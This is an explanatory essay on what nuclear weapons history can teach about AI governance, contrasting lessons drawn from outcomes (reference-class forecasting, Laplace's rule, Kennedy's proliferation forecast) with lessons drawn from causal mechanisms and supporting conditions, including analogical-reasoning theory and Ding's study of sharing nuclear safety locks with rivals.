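# What nuclear history can teach about governing AI: mechanisms, outcomes and levels of analysis

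## The nuclear comparison in AI governance and the two disputes about it

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance covers the laws, treaties and institutions that might steer how companies and states build and use AI. People who work on it often argue from the history of nuclear weapons, but they disagree about what that history can teach. In 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international body take over all dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union objected, and the plan failed. One reader concludes that such plans fail, and expects no better of a world authority for AI. Another asks why this one failed, and whether the same cause is present now.

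Both readers have the facts right but disagree about what one can infer from them. A few terms help to state the disagreement precisely.

### Terms

Someone who argues from history reasons from a past case, the *source case*, to a present one, the *target case*. For the two readers above, the source case is the negotiation of 1946. For someone who asks whether inspectors could visit data centres as they visit uranium plants, the target case is AI.

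An *outcome* is what finally happened in a case. For example, the 1946 plan failed, and nine states have nuclear weapons today.

A *mechanism* is a repeatable process by which a cause produces an effect under stated conditions. A well-known Cold War example is the security dilemma, in which a state builds nuclear bombs for its own safety, its rival feels less safe, and the rival builds them too. *Supporting conditions* are the other facts that must hold for a mechanism to produce its usual effect. Here, the rival needs the means to build a bomb, which the Soviet Union had by 1949 and most states that felt threatened did not.

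The *level of analysis* is the kind of actor whose behaviour one uses to explain events. For example, a historian could explain the growth of the American arsenal at the level of states, through American fear of the Soviet Union, or at the level of organisations, through competition between the air force and the navy for money.

### Nuclear history in brief

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus, a reaction that physicists named fission, and it soon became clear that a bomb was possible in theory. The United States developed the bomb in a secret wartime programme, the Manhattan Project. It tested the first one in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more that August. In 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan for international control that carries his name. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

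In October 1962 the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. In 1968 governments began to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects those states' nuclear plants to check that they keep the promise.

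Washington and Moscow also limited their own arsenals by treaty. The last such agreement, the 2010 New START treaty, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic weapons (Council on Foreign Relations, *Nukes Without Limits*). It expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Russia had offered to keep observing the limits informally for a year, but the United States had not formally answered (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. In May the members of the NPT ended their five-yearly review conference without agreeing on a final document. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, counts this failure among the signs that the arrangements for managing nuclear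 risk have weakened.

The end of New START shows the difference between outcomes and mechanisms. Someone assessing arms control in 2011, when the treaty had just entered into force, would have recorded a success, but by 2026 the treaty had expired. Yet the mechanism of restraint in return for restraint was still Moscow's declared policy after the expiry.

### How common the comparison is

When American officials compare AI to nuclear technology, they mostly cite the building of the bomb. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security side of relations with China. Its twelve members voted unanimously for the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). In the first of its 32 recommendations, they asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals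 or surpasses people in every kind of mental task. They wanted multiyear government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence rating that would give the project priority access to supplies.

A year later President Trump also called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but for a different purpose. His *Executive Order 14363* (2025) launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up scientific research with AI trained on federal data. The programme aims for discoveries in fields such as materials, biotechnology and semiconductors, not for general intelligence.

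Advocates of restraint pick other episodes. In her July essay *Britain’s place in the new world order* (2026), Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, warned that the world could not wait for an "AI equivalent of Hiroshima" before agreeing on guardrails. The Next Web used the phrase in its headline, *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*. In September, a candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI rules modelled on nuclear ones, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The next day, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate, published *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), which includes nuclear weapons among its examples of global risks that governments have managed before.

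The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is overused. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) calls it "ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debate and the press, and judges that it has prevailed over more than fifty alternatives, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. She relies on prominent examples, such as the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, describing the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Nobody seems to have counted how often officials choose this comparison over others. Some clearly use other models, as the European Union did when it based its AI Act largely on product safety law. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) considers nuclear technology alongside three other precedents, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering.

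### What researchers take from nuclear history

There is at least a systematic survey of the scholarly side. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025), a peace researcher at Uppsala University, examines the lessons scholars have drawn from the nuclear domain for AI. She searched two large academic indexes, a preprint server and the open web for journal articles, preprints and reports in English. Her search terms paired "artificial intelligence" with nuclear terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace".

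Hatz kept results that mainly aimed to offer insight into AI risks or AI governance and that drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to include Cold War rivalry in general. She found more works through their reference lists. She then narrowed the set to 43 by excluding works that discussed the comparison without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no explicit recommendation, or argued for extending existing agreements or law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

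These rules would have excluded a scholar who studied nuclear history closely but drew no recommendations from it, so the 43 probably lean towards people who found the comparison useful. Hatz also did not search for works built on other comparisons, so her review cannot show what share of the field uses the nuclear one. It is much better evidence of how people use nuclear history once they have turned to it.

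Hatz sorts the works into four areas, according to the problem their authors want to solve.

Some researchers study the early development and governance of a transformative technology. They most often examine the seven years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test, when scientists knew that a bomb might be possible and a few tried to prevent or control it. Katja Grace, for instance, examines the physicist Leó Szilárd's campaign to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret, and finds that it had limited or ambiguous success. Other researchers study the years from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously discussed giving up national control of the bomb.

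Work on international security and strategy draws on deterrence and the arms race. Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors start from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being destroyed itself. They propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure would deter any state from seeking dominance. Jeffrey Ding instead studied cases in which the United States shared nuclear safety technology with Moscow and Beijing, or failed to. Ding found that sharing more complex technology required more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

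Authors who write about international institutions and agreements repeatedly discuss the IAEA. They usually ask whether AI needs an equivalent, and often list reasons to doubt that it does. Others draw on arms control treaties. Alan Hickey, for example, concludes from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles that verification depends on being able to tell permitted systems from restricted ones.

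The newest area is domestic safety regulation, where research rarely discusses nuclear weapons. It examines civilian nuclear power, alongside aviation, medicines and finance. Topics include how the American nuclear regulator oversees plants, how liability law directs accident claims to the operator, and how operators report incidents so that the rest of the industry can learn from them.

"The nuclear analogy" is therefore a loose name for many different comparisons. Lessons from Szilárd's campaign and from reactor insurance, for example, have little in common beyond their connection to nuclear physics. Some authors reconstruct a single episode in detail, some compare several industries, and some use the precedent mainly to frame a proposal they already have. Hatz also sees a shift over time from the 1940s, the focus of many earlier works, towards the IAEA, the NPT and the arms treaties. She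 attributes this to the speed of AI development, which may change which episode is most relevant faster than researchers can publish. More work has appeared since her review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) offers lessons from the nuclear age, according to its subtitle, and Fujimoto (2026), at an American national laboratory, looks to decades of weapons control for precedents in verification and confidence-building.

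### The two disputes

Underneath the variety lie two questions about method. One concerns outcomes and mechanisms: *can one learn from a historical case what will happen, or only how certain causes work?*

The public statements of 2026 contain both kinds of lesson, often without distinguishing between them. Robinson and Üzümcü argue from an outcome: governments have governed global risks before, so they can do it again. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, has less confidence in that outcome. Browne (2026) writes that humanity has been "fortunate thus far" to avoid destroying itself with nuclear weapons and cannot expect the same fortune with AI beyond its control. If survival owed much to luck, it is a poor guide to what will happen with AI.

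*UK Foreign Secretary Warns World Cannot Wait for 'AI Hiroshima'*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, summarises Cooper as arguing that Britain helped lead the world towards nuclear safety rules after the war, but only once Hiroshima had happened. If the catastrophe is what moved governments to agree, then Cooper, and anyone else who wants agreement without one, has to name another cause that could produce it. Vermeer comes closest to spelling out supporting conditions: an international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI if the AI poses serious and broad risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored.

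The other question is whether the lesson changes with the level of analysis, for example depending on whether one explains the same events by the actions of states or by the workings of organisations. President Trump's order starts with states, describing America as "in a race for global technology dominance". The Perry World House researchers prefer to look at organisations. They argue that the military consequences of AI depend less on what any one model can do than on how armed forces work AI into training, doctrine and routine, which takes years. Gibbons looks at individuals, comparing the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power to decide on a model's release held by the heads of frontier AI companies, those that develop the most capable models.

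The two questions are linked because a mechanism always works through some kind of actor, who takes fright, keeps a secret or follows a routine. For example, two of the works that Hatz reviews treat secrecy around the bomb differently. Toby Ord considers rival programmes. Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, so Ord expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak as well. He therefore argues against putting off safety research until just before such AI arrives, because rivals would be close behind and little time would remain. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe are also concerned that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside the organisation that keeps it.

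These lessons are compatible, but testing them in AI requires different evidence. Whether Ord's mechanism operates there depends on how well rival states and companies can steal or reproduce each other's ideas. To look for the damage to deliberation, an investigator has to know what a company or ministry conceals from its own staff, and whether the people who could spot a mistake get to see it. A reader interested only in outcomes can put off choosing a level of analysis for a while, since the 1946 plan failed whether governments or their bureaucracies wrecked it, but a reader interested in mechanisms has to establish early who did what.

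## The case for learning from outcomes

Historians still argue about why so few states built nuclear weapons, but the number that did is hardly in doubt. This makes outcomes useful to a government that must soon decide whether to seek an AI treaty, because it can count how many earlier treaties worked and how many failed without waiting for agreement on why. Direct evidence about AI is also thin. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call the scientific foundations of AI immature, and for that reason include historical cases in the evidence they want policymakers to use.

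Defenders of learning from outcomes also make the bolder claim that a detailed causal account can make a forecast worse. This claim comes from research on how people plan.

### Reference-class forecasting

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a school curriculum about judgement and decision making. After about a year, he asked the members to write down how long a complete draft would take. They estimated 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert in curriculum development, how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert replied that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished about eight years later. *Kahneman's planning anecdote*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reprints the story as Kahneman and Dan Lovallo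 told it in 1993.

The expert already knew how the other teams had fared, but had not used that knowledge when first asked for an estimate. Kahneman and Lovallo, who tell this story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, call this way of forecasting the *inside view*. They argue that people treat the problem in front of them as unique, predict from plans and scenarios, and neglect past statistics. Someone who takes the *outside view* asks only how similar cases turned out.

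Reference-class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out three steps:

1. Find a reference class, a set of similar past cases. It must be broad enough for statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the cases to be comparable.
2. Work out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new case in that distribution.

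Flyvbjerg developed the method for transport projects. On average, rail projects cost 44.7 per cent more than planners had forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8 per cent more, and roads 20.4 per cent more. The forecasts had not improved in the 70 years for which Flyvbjerg had data. A planner who knows the average overrun for rail can raise an estimate of £1 billion to about £1.45 billion without examining the project's tunnels or contractors. In 2004 the British government adopted the method for appraising large transport projects.

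The correction works even though the cause of the overruns varies. Flyvbjerg writes that planners may sincerely believe their optimistic figures, or they may understate costs on purpose to win funding, which is more likely when political pressure is high. A forecaster can estimate what a railway will cost without deciding between these explanations, because past overruns reflect both. But Flyvbjerg adds that self-deception and lying need different cures, so preventing the next overrun requires knowing the cause.

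### Why detailed stories mislead

A plan usually describes one route to success, but a project can fail in many ways. In a book extract in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman points out that most of these are individually too improbable to foresee, but that in a big project something will probably go wrong. Although the curriculum team could not have listed the events that would delay it, the record of other teams included the effects of such events.

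People also judge chains of events badly. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, cite research in which people judging a process with several stages treated their best guesses about the early stages as certain. Suppose an AI treaty requires one government to propose it, a rival to accept inspection, both legislatures to approve and the inspectors to gain real access. If each step has an 80 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has a chance of 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. The sequence is easy to believe because each step looks likely, but it is more likely to fail than to succeed.

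Pessimists can make the same mistake. When a forecaster describes step by step how an AI race must end in disaster, the probabilities of those steps also have to be multiplied, and the forecaster may be treating the early steps as certain.

### A test on eight conflicts

Unlike the outcomes of railways, those of treaties and arms races depend on what opponents decide. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested whether past cases help to predict such decisions. A 2004 working version describes the experiment in detail.

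They used eight real conflicts, and disguised them where experts might otherwise have known the ending:

- Troops from two neighbouring countries massed at the border in a dispute over a dam.
- Nurses threatened further strikes over pay.
- Professional sports players demanded 55 per cent of gross revenues.
- A telecommunications company made a hostile bid for another.
- Artists occupied a gallery to demand government support.
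- An employee contested the downgrading of her job.
- An appliance maker proposed an unusual sales arrangement to a supermarket chain.
- Managers at a manufacturer had to decide how far to invest in an expensive new technology.

For each conflict, the researchers wrote a description of up to two pages and a list of three to six possible outcomes. Some experts chose the outcome they thought most likely. Others had to describe as many similar past cases as they could, list how each resembled the conflict and differed from it, and rate its similarity from 0 to 10. They then matched the ending of each past case to an outcome on the list. In the example questionnaire printed in the paper, an expert considering the telecommunications bid rated a bank takeover 8, a merger of government agencies 4 and a merger of two facilities 3.

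The researchers, rather than the experts, then made the forecast by predicting that the new conflict would end the same way as the past case with the highest rating. For the expert in the example, that meant predicting that the bid would end as the bank takeover had.

Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for unaided experts and an expected 28 per cent for random guesses. The analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts and worse in the nurses' dispute. The largest gain was in the dispute over the dam, where they were right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for unaided experts. On the hostile bid they were right only 8 per cent of the time, but no unaided expert was right. Accuracy rose to 60 per cent when an expert could think of at least two past cases and had direct experience of the closest one, but that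 figure is based on only 23 forecasts.

After listing their cases, the experts also made their own predictions. In 22 instances they predicted a different outcome from the one their cases implied, and they were right a quarter of the time. The mechanical rule, applied to the same experts' cases, was right 45 per cent of the time. This is the study's most useful result for defenders of learning from outcomes, because it suggests that people lose accuracy when they explain away a precedent.

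Green and Armstrong also tried four rules that used all 210 recalled cases instead of each expert's closest one, including a rule that predicted the most common outcome. All four were right only 39 or 40 per cent of the time, which does not support simple counting. The advantage therefore depended partly on the experts' judgement of which case was most similar. They rated the cases after writing down similarities and differences, and some of them were probably thinking about causes as they did so.

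Asking people to think in frequencies is not enough either. In their other 2004 study, Green and Armstrong told some students to imagine 100 situations like the one described and to say how many would end in each way. Those students were right 33 per cent of the time, the same rate as students who picked the most likely outcome. Imagined cases add no information, whereas the experts in the analogy study drew on real ones.

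Eight conflicts is a small sample, and the researchers did not assign experts to the two methods at random. In a later test, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2015) found a much smaller benefit. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events* reports that structured analogies improved accuracy by an average of 5.1 per cent over unaided judgement.

On the same eight conflicts, the most accurate method used no precedents. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) had students play the parties and act out each dispute. Their decisions matched the real ones 62 per cent of the time. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, managed 31 per cent, no better than students who used their own judgement. The result gives some support to both sides of the dispute over method. The role-players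 did well by re-enacting the process that led to the outcome, which favours studying mechanisms, but the game theorists' expertise in explaining strategic behaviour gave them no advantage over untrained students.

### Kennedy's warning and the nine nuclear states

Nuclear history includes a famous forecast that can be checked against the outcome. On 21 March 1963, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy answered that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He feared that later in the 1970s an American president might have to deal with as many as 25 nuclear-armed countries (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*).

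*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists nine states that have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Vermeer counts ten states that have ever acquired the bomb, including South Africa, which gave it up, and estimates that dozens could have acquired it.

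Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-making organisation Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk magazine that Kennedy's numbers came from a secret study that the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. McNamara thought eight more states might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had it by then. India tested a device in 1974 and South Africa built its weapons later, while the other four never built any. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list, eventually built weapons.

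Other experts made similar mistakes. Robichaud cites a survey by the scholar Moeed Yusuf, who found that an overwhelming majority of studies from 1949 to 1964 treated the spread of the bomb to more states as inevitable. After India's test, the CIA named ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to follow, but only three states have acquired the bomb since. American analysts had also made the opposite mistake. In 1949 they thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, and it tested one within months. Planners' forecasts for railways are usually wrong in the same direction, so they can be corrected by a standard amount. The nuclear forecasts were wrong in both directions, so they give a reason for wider margins of error but not for a standard correction.

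Kennedy's warning was also conditional. He said there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 "unless we are successful", and he was arguing for a treaty at the time. Governments then did a good deal to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, including negotiating the NPT. The low count therefore doesn't show whether Kennedy exaggerated the danger or described it correctly and governments averted it.

Robichaud's lesson for AI is that "the possible is not inevitable". Nuclear weapons have not spread to every state able to build them, and this one counterexample refutes the common assumption that any powerful technology will spread to everyone able to build it. The refutation holds whether alliances, inspections, threats or moral revulsion held states back. A minister can cite nuclear weapons in reply to the claim that limits on AI are pointless because no powerful technology has ever stayed in few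 hands.

This is a real but modest use of an outcome. The count does not show that AI *will* stay in few hands, or what would keep it there. Like the official who wants to prevent cost overruns, a government that wanted to repeat the result would need to know the cause, so that it could decide whether to put its effort into alliances or inspectors.

The lesson also depends on which outcome one counts. The effort to contain the bomb went surprisingly well if judged by the number of nuclear states, which stayed far below Kennedy's figure. The size of the arsenals is much less encouraging. According to Robichaud, the United States and the Soviet Union were still aiming 57,000 weapons at each other when the Cold War ended. Someone applying this history to AI would similarly have to decide whether to worry about how many actors have the most capable systems or about how capable the leaders' systems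 become.

### Laplace's rule and the choice of class

Kahneman's expert could recall a fair number of curriculum teams. Attempts to put a dangerous technology under international control are much rarer, and with so few cases the raw success rate is a poor estimate of the chance of success. If one plan has been tried and it failed, the rate is zero, which taken literally would mean that no such plan could ever work.

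The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for this situation. If *s* is the number of successes and *n* the number of attempts, the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule follows from assuming that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before we see any cases, and that the attempts are independent draws with the same unknown rate. Averaging the possible rates, weighted by how well each fits the cases, then gives Laplace's fraction. This is the share of successes in the record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

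If the reference class is "plans for an international body to own and run a dangerous technology", and the American plan of 1946 is its only member, then *s* = 0 and *n* = 1, and the estimate for a similar AI plan is (0 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 1/3. With no cases at all the rule gives 1/2, so a single failure lowers the estimate only from 1/2 to 1/3. The estimate is also very uncertain, since on Laplace's assumptions there is a 95 per cent probability that the true success rate lies between about 0.01 and 0.84.

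Now suppose a wider class, "attempts by rival states to limit a dangerous technology by agreement", has ten members, six of which succeeded. These numbers are invented for illustration. The estimate becomes (6 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 58 per cent, and the 95 per cent range narrows to between 31 and 83 per cent.

So the same proposal has a 33 per cent chance in one class and a 58 per cent chance in the other. Laplace's rule does not determine which class is right. If the 1946 plan failed because it asked states to give up ownership of their atomic plants, an AI treaty that only limited the size of systems would belong in the wider class. If the plan failed because only one side had the bomb, the relevant feature is whether one country leads in AI, and neither class sorts cases by that feature. Choosing a class therefore requires a causal claim about which features affect the result.

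A reference class can mislead badly. According to Robichaud, Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that "so far no country has resisted the temptation" to build the bomb once physically able to. If Healey was right, the record when Kennedy spoke was four out of four, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of 5/6 for the next capable state. Applied to McNamara's eight candidates, that would predict between six and seven new nuclear powers. Only four of the eight built a bomb. Healey was reasoning from outcomes, as the method recommends, but the first states to build the bomb were presumably among the keenest to have it, so they were a poor guide to the rest.

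The choice is wider still for AI, because people disagree about what kind of technology it is. For Vermeer, the answer depends on how AI develops. The loose governance of the internet may be a suitable model if AI poses little risk, but genetic engineering may be a better one if AI is dangerous and easy to obtain. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the right reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent. Both problems apply to AI, and some of the outcomes that people fear most from it have never happened with any technology.

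Forecasters can try to compensate by adjusting the result. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) allows for such adjustments once the forecaster has compared the project with its class. But a forecaster who gives an AI treaty better odds than its class again needs a view of which differences matter.

Defenders of outcomes can accept all this and keep the method. Their best reply is to use several reference classes and report the range of estimates. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *inside vs outside view* suggests saying "an" outside view rather than "the" outside view, and links to a post on using many of them. In the example above, an honest forecaster would report 33 to 58 per cent, name both classes and explain why each might apply. Ideally, the forecaster would choose the classes before looking up how their members turned out,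 since it is otherwise easy to pick the one that gives the desired answer.

This makes the causal assumptions visible and keeps them few. A forecaster who says "ownership is the feature that matters" makes one claim, and a critic can challenge it by proposing a different class and recalculating. Someone who predicts a negotiation move by move makes a dozen claims, and a mistake in any of them can make the forecast wrong.

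However, the spread is only as reliable as the list of classes, and the method does not show when that list is complete. A forecaster in 1963 who used both Healey's record and a class of states protected by a nuclear-armed ally would rightly have reported a wide range. But to think of the second class, the forecaster would have had to suspect that protection affects whether a state builds the bomb.

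## The case for learning from mechanisms

Anyone who suspects that an ally's protection affects whether a state builds the bomb already has a mechanism in mind, namely that a state has less need of its own nuclear weapons if it can rely on an ally's. People who want to learn from mechanisms argue that reasoning from history should start with such mechanisms, because they determine which past cases resemble the present one.

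In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that decision-makers pay more attention to what happened than to why it happened. They see that a policy came before a success or a disaster, assume the policy caused it, and apply the lesson widely without checking whether the new situation resembles the old one in the ways that matter.

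In the Munich agreement of 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. War followed within a year, and many later politicians concluded that concessions encourage aggressors. But Hitler wanted far more than anyone was willing to concede. An adversary who mainly fears attack might become less hostile after the same concession.

### Which similarities matter

Nuclear technology and AI share many features, but most of them are irrelevant to any given question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates the problem with an argument from 1785. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun as Earth does, that they rotate, and that several have moons, and he thought it reasonable to suppose that they might have inhabitants too.

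In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments like this as a table with one column for each case. *Horizontal* relations run across the table and are similarities between the cases, such as Earth and Mars both having at least one moon. *Vertical* relations run down a column and connect facts within one case. For example, there would be a vertical relation between having a moon and supporting life if the moon helped the planet support life. Reid gave many horizontal relations but did not explain how any of the shared features contributed to life on Earth.

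Hesse required that the vertical relations be causal and that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target case. Suppose someone argues that AI needs an equivalent of the IAEA because both technologies are powerful, useful in peace and war, and objects of rivalry. The argument fails Hesse's test unless they explain how one of those features helped the IAEA do its work.

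Her test is arguably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including its colour, crooked path and smell. He correctly guessed that lightning would share a thirteenth, attraction to metal points, although he knew of no causal link between that property and the others. But Franklin offered his list as a reason to try an experiment that could quickly test his guess. A government that founds the wrong kind of international agency may need years to discover its mistake, so it has more reason to look for a causal link before acting.

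The psychologist Dedre Gentner developed a different test. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which different things share the same system of relations, whether or not the things themselves are alike. Physicists once compared the atom to the solar system because in both a small body circles a larger one that attracts it, even though an electron does not look like a planet. Under Gentner's 1983 structure-mapping theory, connected relations carry over better than isolated features. "Each side arms because it fears the other" is therefore a better candidate for transfer from the Cold War to AI than "there were two superpowers", because it links several facts in a chain of causes.

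A close match in structure can still mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of arguing that simple organisms might live on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars is freezing today, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, and Gentner's principle therefore favours life there now. But cold hinders life, so the ancient planet was more likely to support it. The same problem could arise with treaties. If two AI powers distrust each other as deeply as Washington and Moscow did, the cases are more alike, but that distrust also makes an agreement less likely.

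The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore begins with the vertical relations. His first condition is that the source case must show a clear connection between the features the two cases share and the further feature one wants to predict. His second is that there must be some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no known difference between the cases at a critical point.

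One proposal for governing AI is to send inspectors to data centres. IAEA inspectors can detect cheating partly because a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure and account for. Once an advocate has explained this, a critic can ask whether developing a dangerous AI system also requires something that inspectors can measure. Other differences, such as AI having more commercial uses than uranium, matter only if they affect the answer.

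### Why the same mechanism can end differently

Someone who has identified the right mechanism may still not know what it will produce. In *A Plea for Mechanisms* (1998), the social theorist Jon Elster describes mechanisms as common and recognisable causal patterns whose triggers are generally unknown or whose effects are indeterminate. A mechanism supports only the claim "if A, then sometimes B", rather than the "if A, then always B" of a scientific law.

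Elster gives two reasons for this. One is that the same cause can sometimes trigger either of two mechanisms, and nobody knows in advance which. Some children of alcoholics drink heavily, while others never drink. China's first nuclear test in 1964 worried both India and Japan. India tested its own device in 1974, while Japan relied on American protection.

In other cases both mechanisms operate at once, in opposite directions. A higher tax on wages makes each extra hour of work less rewarding, but it also makes people poorer, which gives them a reason to work more. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests but also greatly enlarged its arsenal. Fear of nuclear war and fear of weakness plausibly contributed to both decisions, and someone who knew only that the crisis had frightened Soviet leaders could not have predicted which fear would matter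 more.

In *Context and Causal Mechanisms in Political Analysis* (2009), the political scientists Tulia Falleti and Julia Lynch treat mechanisms as portable, meaning that the same one can operate in many places and periods. The result depends on how the mechanism interacts with its context, including the institutions around it and the timing. On this view, a historian can apply a mechanism from nuclear history to AI, but has to work out the outcome from conditions in the new case.

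Elster accepts that mechanisms often let us explain an event that we could not have predicted. In Green's experiment with eight disguised conflicts, experts on strategic behaviour predicted the decisions no better than students did. A minister who wants to know the chance that an AI treaty will succeed may get a more useful answer from a rough estimate of what share of past treaties succeeded.

Defenders of mechanisms can reply that an analogy can be useful without yielding a probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calling a conclusion "plausible" can mean either that it has a certain probability or just that there are enough grounds to investigate it further. A mechanism from nuclear history can be plausible in the second sense long before anyone can estimate its probability, and it also suggests what to investigate.

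### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the policy analyst Jeremy Hardie turned these ideas into a procedure. They wrote *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012) for officials who learn that a policy succeeded somewhere and want to know whether to adopt it. Simplified a little, their method has three steps:

1. State the causal principle by which the policy produced its result in the original place.
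2. List the supporting conditions that the principle needed there.
3. Check whether the principle can operate in the new place, and whether each condition holds.

Class sizes in American schools show why the second step matters. In the 1980s, young children in a Tennessee experiment learned more in smaller classes. California cut class sizes across the state from 1996, with disappointing results. Tennessee had run its experiment only in schools with enough space, and had found enough qualified teachers. California needed thousands of new teachers and classrooms at once, so schools hired people without full qualifications and took over rooms used for other purposes.

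The first step is hard because an official can state the principle too narrowly. A project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu improved children's nutrition, partly by advising mothers about food. A similar project in Bangladesh achieved much less. In many of the Bangladeshi households, men did the shopping and the husband's mother decided who ate what. Advising mothers worked in Tamil Nadu only because mothers there controlled the children's food, so the principle that might have transferred was "advise whoever controls the food".

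Lessons from nuclear history carry the same risk. During the Cold War, governments ran the weapons programmes, so an agreement between governments bound the people who built the weapons. But private companies develop most of the leading AI systems. An adviser who would apply the principle "get governments to agree" to AI may need a broader principle, "get agreement from whoever controls development".

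The procedure has the same problem as step-by-step forecasts, because the probabilities of its steps multiply. An adviser might be 90 per cent sure of the principle. If the principle is right, the adviser is 80 per cent sure that it can operate in the new case, and if it can, 70 per cent sure that the supporting conditions hold. The chance that the whole argument is sound is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent, and it can never be higher than the chance of the least likely step.

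Still, this figure is not the probability of the outcome, which might come about in some other way. The adviser can improve the estimate through further research, which might raise it from 70 per cent to 95, or show that a condition is missing and that the government would have to supply it. The adviser can't improve a success rate from past cases in this way, since nobody can add to the list of cold-war treaties.

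### Sharing nuclear safety technology with rivals

Jeffrey Ding's study of American help with nuclear safety, *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), suits this approach because the results varied. The United States had a reason to make its rivals' weapons safer, since an accidental or unauthorised launch could have started a war. It shared some techniques and withheld others.

The best-known technique is the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s American officials let the Soviet Union know about these locks, although the two countries were enemies. The early versions were simple enough that a Soviet engineer who understood the idea could design one without seeing an American warhead.

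By the 1990s engineers were building the locks deep into the warhead, so explaining them fully meant discussing how the weapon worked. But from 1994 to 2005 American and Russian weapons scientists worked together on sensitive subjects, such as how to store and monitor material for bombs. They agreed on security guidelines beforehand and concentrated on procedures and general techniques, not specific designs.

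A similar exchange with China began in 1994 and ended in 1999, when a congressional report accused China of stealing American weapons secrets. China had asked for help with the locks, but the United States did not provide it.

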